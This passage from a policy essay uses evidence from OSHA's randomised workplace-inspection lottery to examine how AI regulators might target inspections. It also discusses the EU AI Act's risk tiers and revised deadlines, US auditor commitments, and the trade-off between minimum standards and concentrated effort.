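Inspecting the high tier prevents 14 units of harm. If the regulator goes by past incidents, it inspects the two chatbots and prevents 15. If it goes by predicted harm, it inspects the triage assistant and the companion chatbot and prevents 16. Choosing at random prevents 14.5 on average. Inspecting the recruitment tool and the companion chatbot is best and prevents 22, but the regulator has to know how much each inspection would achieve to find that choice. Random inspections do about as well as the first three rules without using any information, and they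 produce the data a regulator needs to estimate the effect of inspecting.

### What workplace inspections in the United States showed

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has such data. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme that listed the workplaces that had had the highest injury rates two years earlier. Local offices that couldn't visit every workplace on their list inspected a random selection.

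Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this lottery to measure the effect of inspections. Their sample from the 2001–2010 lists had 6,977 cases in which the lottery chose a workplace for inspection and 9,164 in which it didn't. They found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries (those that kept someone off work) over five years, a reduction of 9%.

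They then trained one machine-learning model to predict injuries at each workplace and another to predict how much an inspection would reduce them. They trained the models on half of the sample, tested them on the other half and repeated this with 250 random splits. They then estimated how many injuries OSHA would have prevented with the same number of inspections under other rules for choosing workplaces. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results.

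| Rule | Injuries prevented, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Actual programme | 1 |
| Worst injury records over four years | 1.9 |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 |
| Largest predicted effect of an inspection | 2.2 |

Using four years of records instead of one produced three quarters of the possible gain, and machine learning added much less. A single bad year is often bad luck, and an inspector who arrives two years later may find little to correct. A four-year average is also easier to explain to the companies concerned.

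The size of the effect is less certain than these ratios suggest. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports the analysis that the researchers had planned in advance. In that analysis, an inspection reduced serious injuries by 4%, or 0.8 injuries, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The estimate is conservative because inspectors visited 24% of the comparison workplaces within the next three years anyway.

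The alternative rules also rely on extrapolating to workplaces outside the lottery. In their online appendix, Johnson and colleagues show that their model predicted injuries about as well at these workplaces as at those in the lottery. They could not check the predicted effects of inspections in the same way, since nobody can observe one workplace both with and without an inspection.

### What carries over to AI

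OSHA's programme depended on good records. Employers had to log every work-related injury. OSHA checked a random sample of their returns against those logs and imposed large fines for inaccurate returns. AI regulators have nothing comparable, because companies rarely report AI incidents themselves. Past incidents would therefore be a worse guide for AI than they were for factories.

Even OSHA's records missed some dangerous workplaces. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* points out that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many companies that follow the rules, and misses companies that under-report injuries or whose dangerous conditions have not yet hurt anyone badly. An AI system that could cause a catastrophe but has not yet done so is like a company in the last group.

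Companies may also adapt to the rule, though Johnson and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. A workplace just above the cutoff for OSHA's main list was 31 percentage points more likely to get an inspection than one just below it, but injury rates did not bunch below the cutoff. Among workplaces that inspectors didn't visit, those just above the cutoff had no fewer injuries afterwards than those just below.

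That result probably won't carry over to large AI developers. OSHA's cutoffs changed from year to year and applied to injuries from two years before, and a workplace learned that it was on the list only when an inspector arrived. A large AI developer knows that regulators are watching it and has lawyers to study any published rule. If reported incidents bring inspections, the developer has a reason to report fewer. Suppose an inspection costs a company $50,000 in staff time and the regulator checks 5% of incident logs at random. The fine for hiding an incident must then exceed $1 million to make reporting cheaper. If the regulator checked 20% of logs, the fine would only have to exceed $250,000.

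OSHA's lottery would be harder to repeat with AI developers. The trial had over 16,000 cases and only just detected an effect, while the most advanced models come from a handful of companies. There are many more deployers, so a regulator could choose at random which hospitals' assistants to inspect, measure errors the same way in all of them, whether or not they were inspected, and learn within a year or two whether inspections help.

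### Europe's tiers and America's auditors

The EU's AI Act allocates effort mainly by risk tier. It bans some uses and places heavy duties, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, on high-risk ones. Providers of some other systems must tell people they are dealing with AI, and most systems are subject to few specific duties. Separate rules apply to the most advanced general-purpose models.

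The high-risk tier is not yet in operation. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the main duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. On 2 December 2026, new prohibitions took effect and the duty to mark synthetic content began to cover generators that were already on the market before August, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

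Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and major disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, 10 if someone has died and 2 if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The rules that define which systems are high-risk are delayed, so this duty will probably have little practical effect before the end of 2027. Developers of the most advanced models already have to report serious incidents without undue delay.

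Tiers are simple to apply and need no incident data, which suits a regulator that has little. But they classify products by field of use, and don't measure how much an inspection would achieve or how well a particular company protects its users. European regulators will still have to choose which companies in the high-risk tier to inspect. They have until December 2027 to collect the information for that choice, and a standard incident log would be a good start.

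The United States has relied on voluntary commitments from AI developers. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may have to start work before anyone has agreed what they should check.

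Auditing developers is an efficient use of few auditors, because an improvement to a shared model reaches every customer. But the accord leaves out the hospitals and banks that decide what a model may do in their own systems, as well as other developers that attackers could target instead. Auditors may also be less independent when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund.

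### Minimum standards or concentrated effort

Concentrating effort where it prevents the most harm can be unfair to people who use low-priority deployments. Suppose a hospital with 5,000 patients and a rural clinic with 1,000 use the same medical assistant, and each unit of effort halves the risk at the place that receives it. The plan with the lowest total harm leaves the same expected loss at both places, so each patient at the clinic faces five times the risk of a patient at the hospital, even though the plan values every patient equally. If the defender measures losses by revenue, the gap will be even wider for people who can pay less.

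A minimum standard limits such gaps. In the running example, requiring at least one unit for every deployment changes the best plan from 2, 2, 0 to 2, 1, 1. The total expected loss rises from 6 to 6.5, because the loss from the coding agent rises from 1.5 to 3 while the loss from the chatbot falls from 2 to 1. Whether this trade is fair depends on who bears those losses and can't be determined from the models.

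When defenders act separately, minimum standards can move companies out of the equilibrium in which each waits for the others to act. They also leave attackers fewer easy targets to switch to, and a regulator can write them without estimating the harm from each product.

However, a standard can cost a small clinic almost as much as a large hospital, and the clinic may give up a useful assistant because of it. Effort spread thinly can also achieve nothing. For example, a monitoring tool may catch nothing until it receives three units of effort. The best candidates for a universal minimum are therefore measures that work at small scale, such as removing permissions that an agent never uses, keeping an incident log and providing an off switch. Inspectors and red-teamers are too scarce to send everywhere, so a regulator can concentrate them where they prevent the most harm. If some of them work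 on the model that the hospital and the clinic share, their improvements also protect the clinic's patients.
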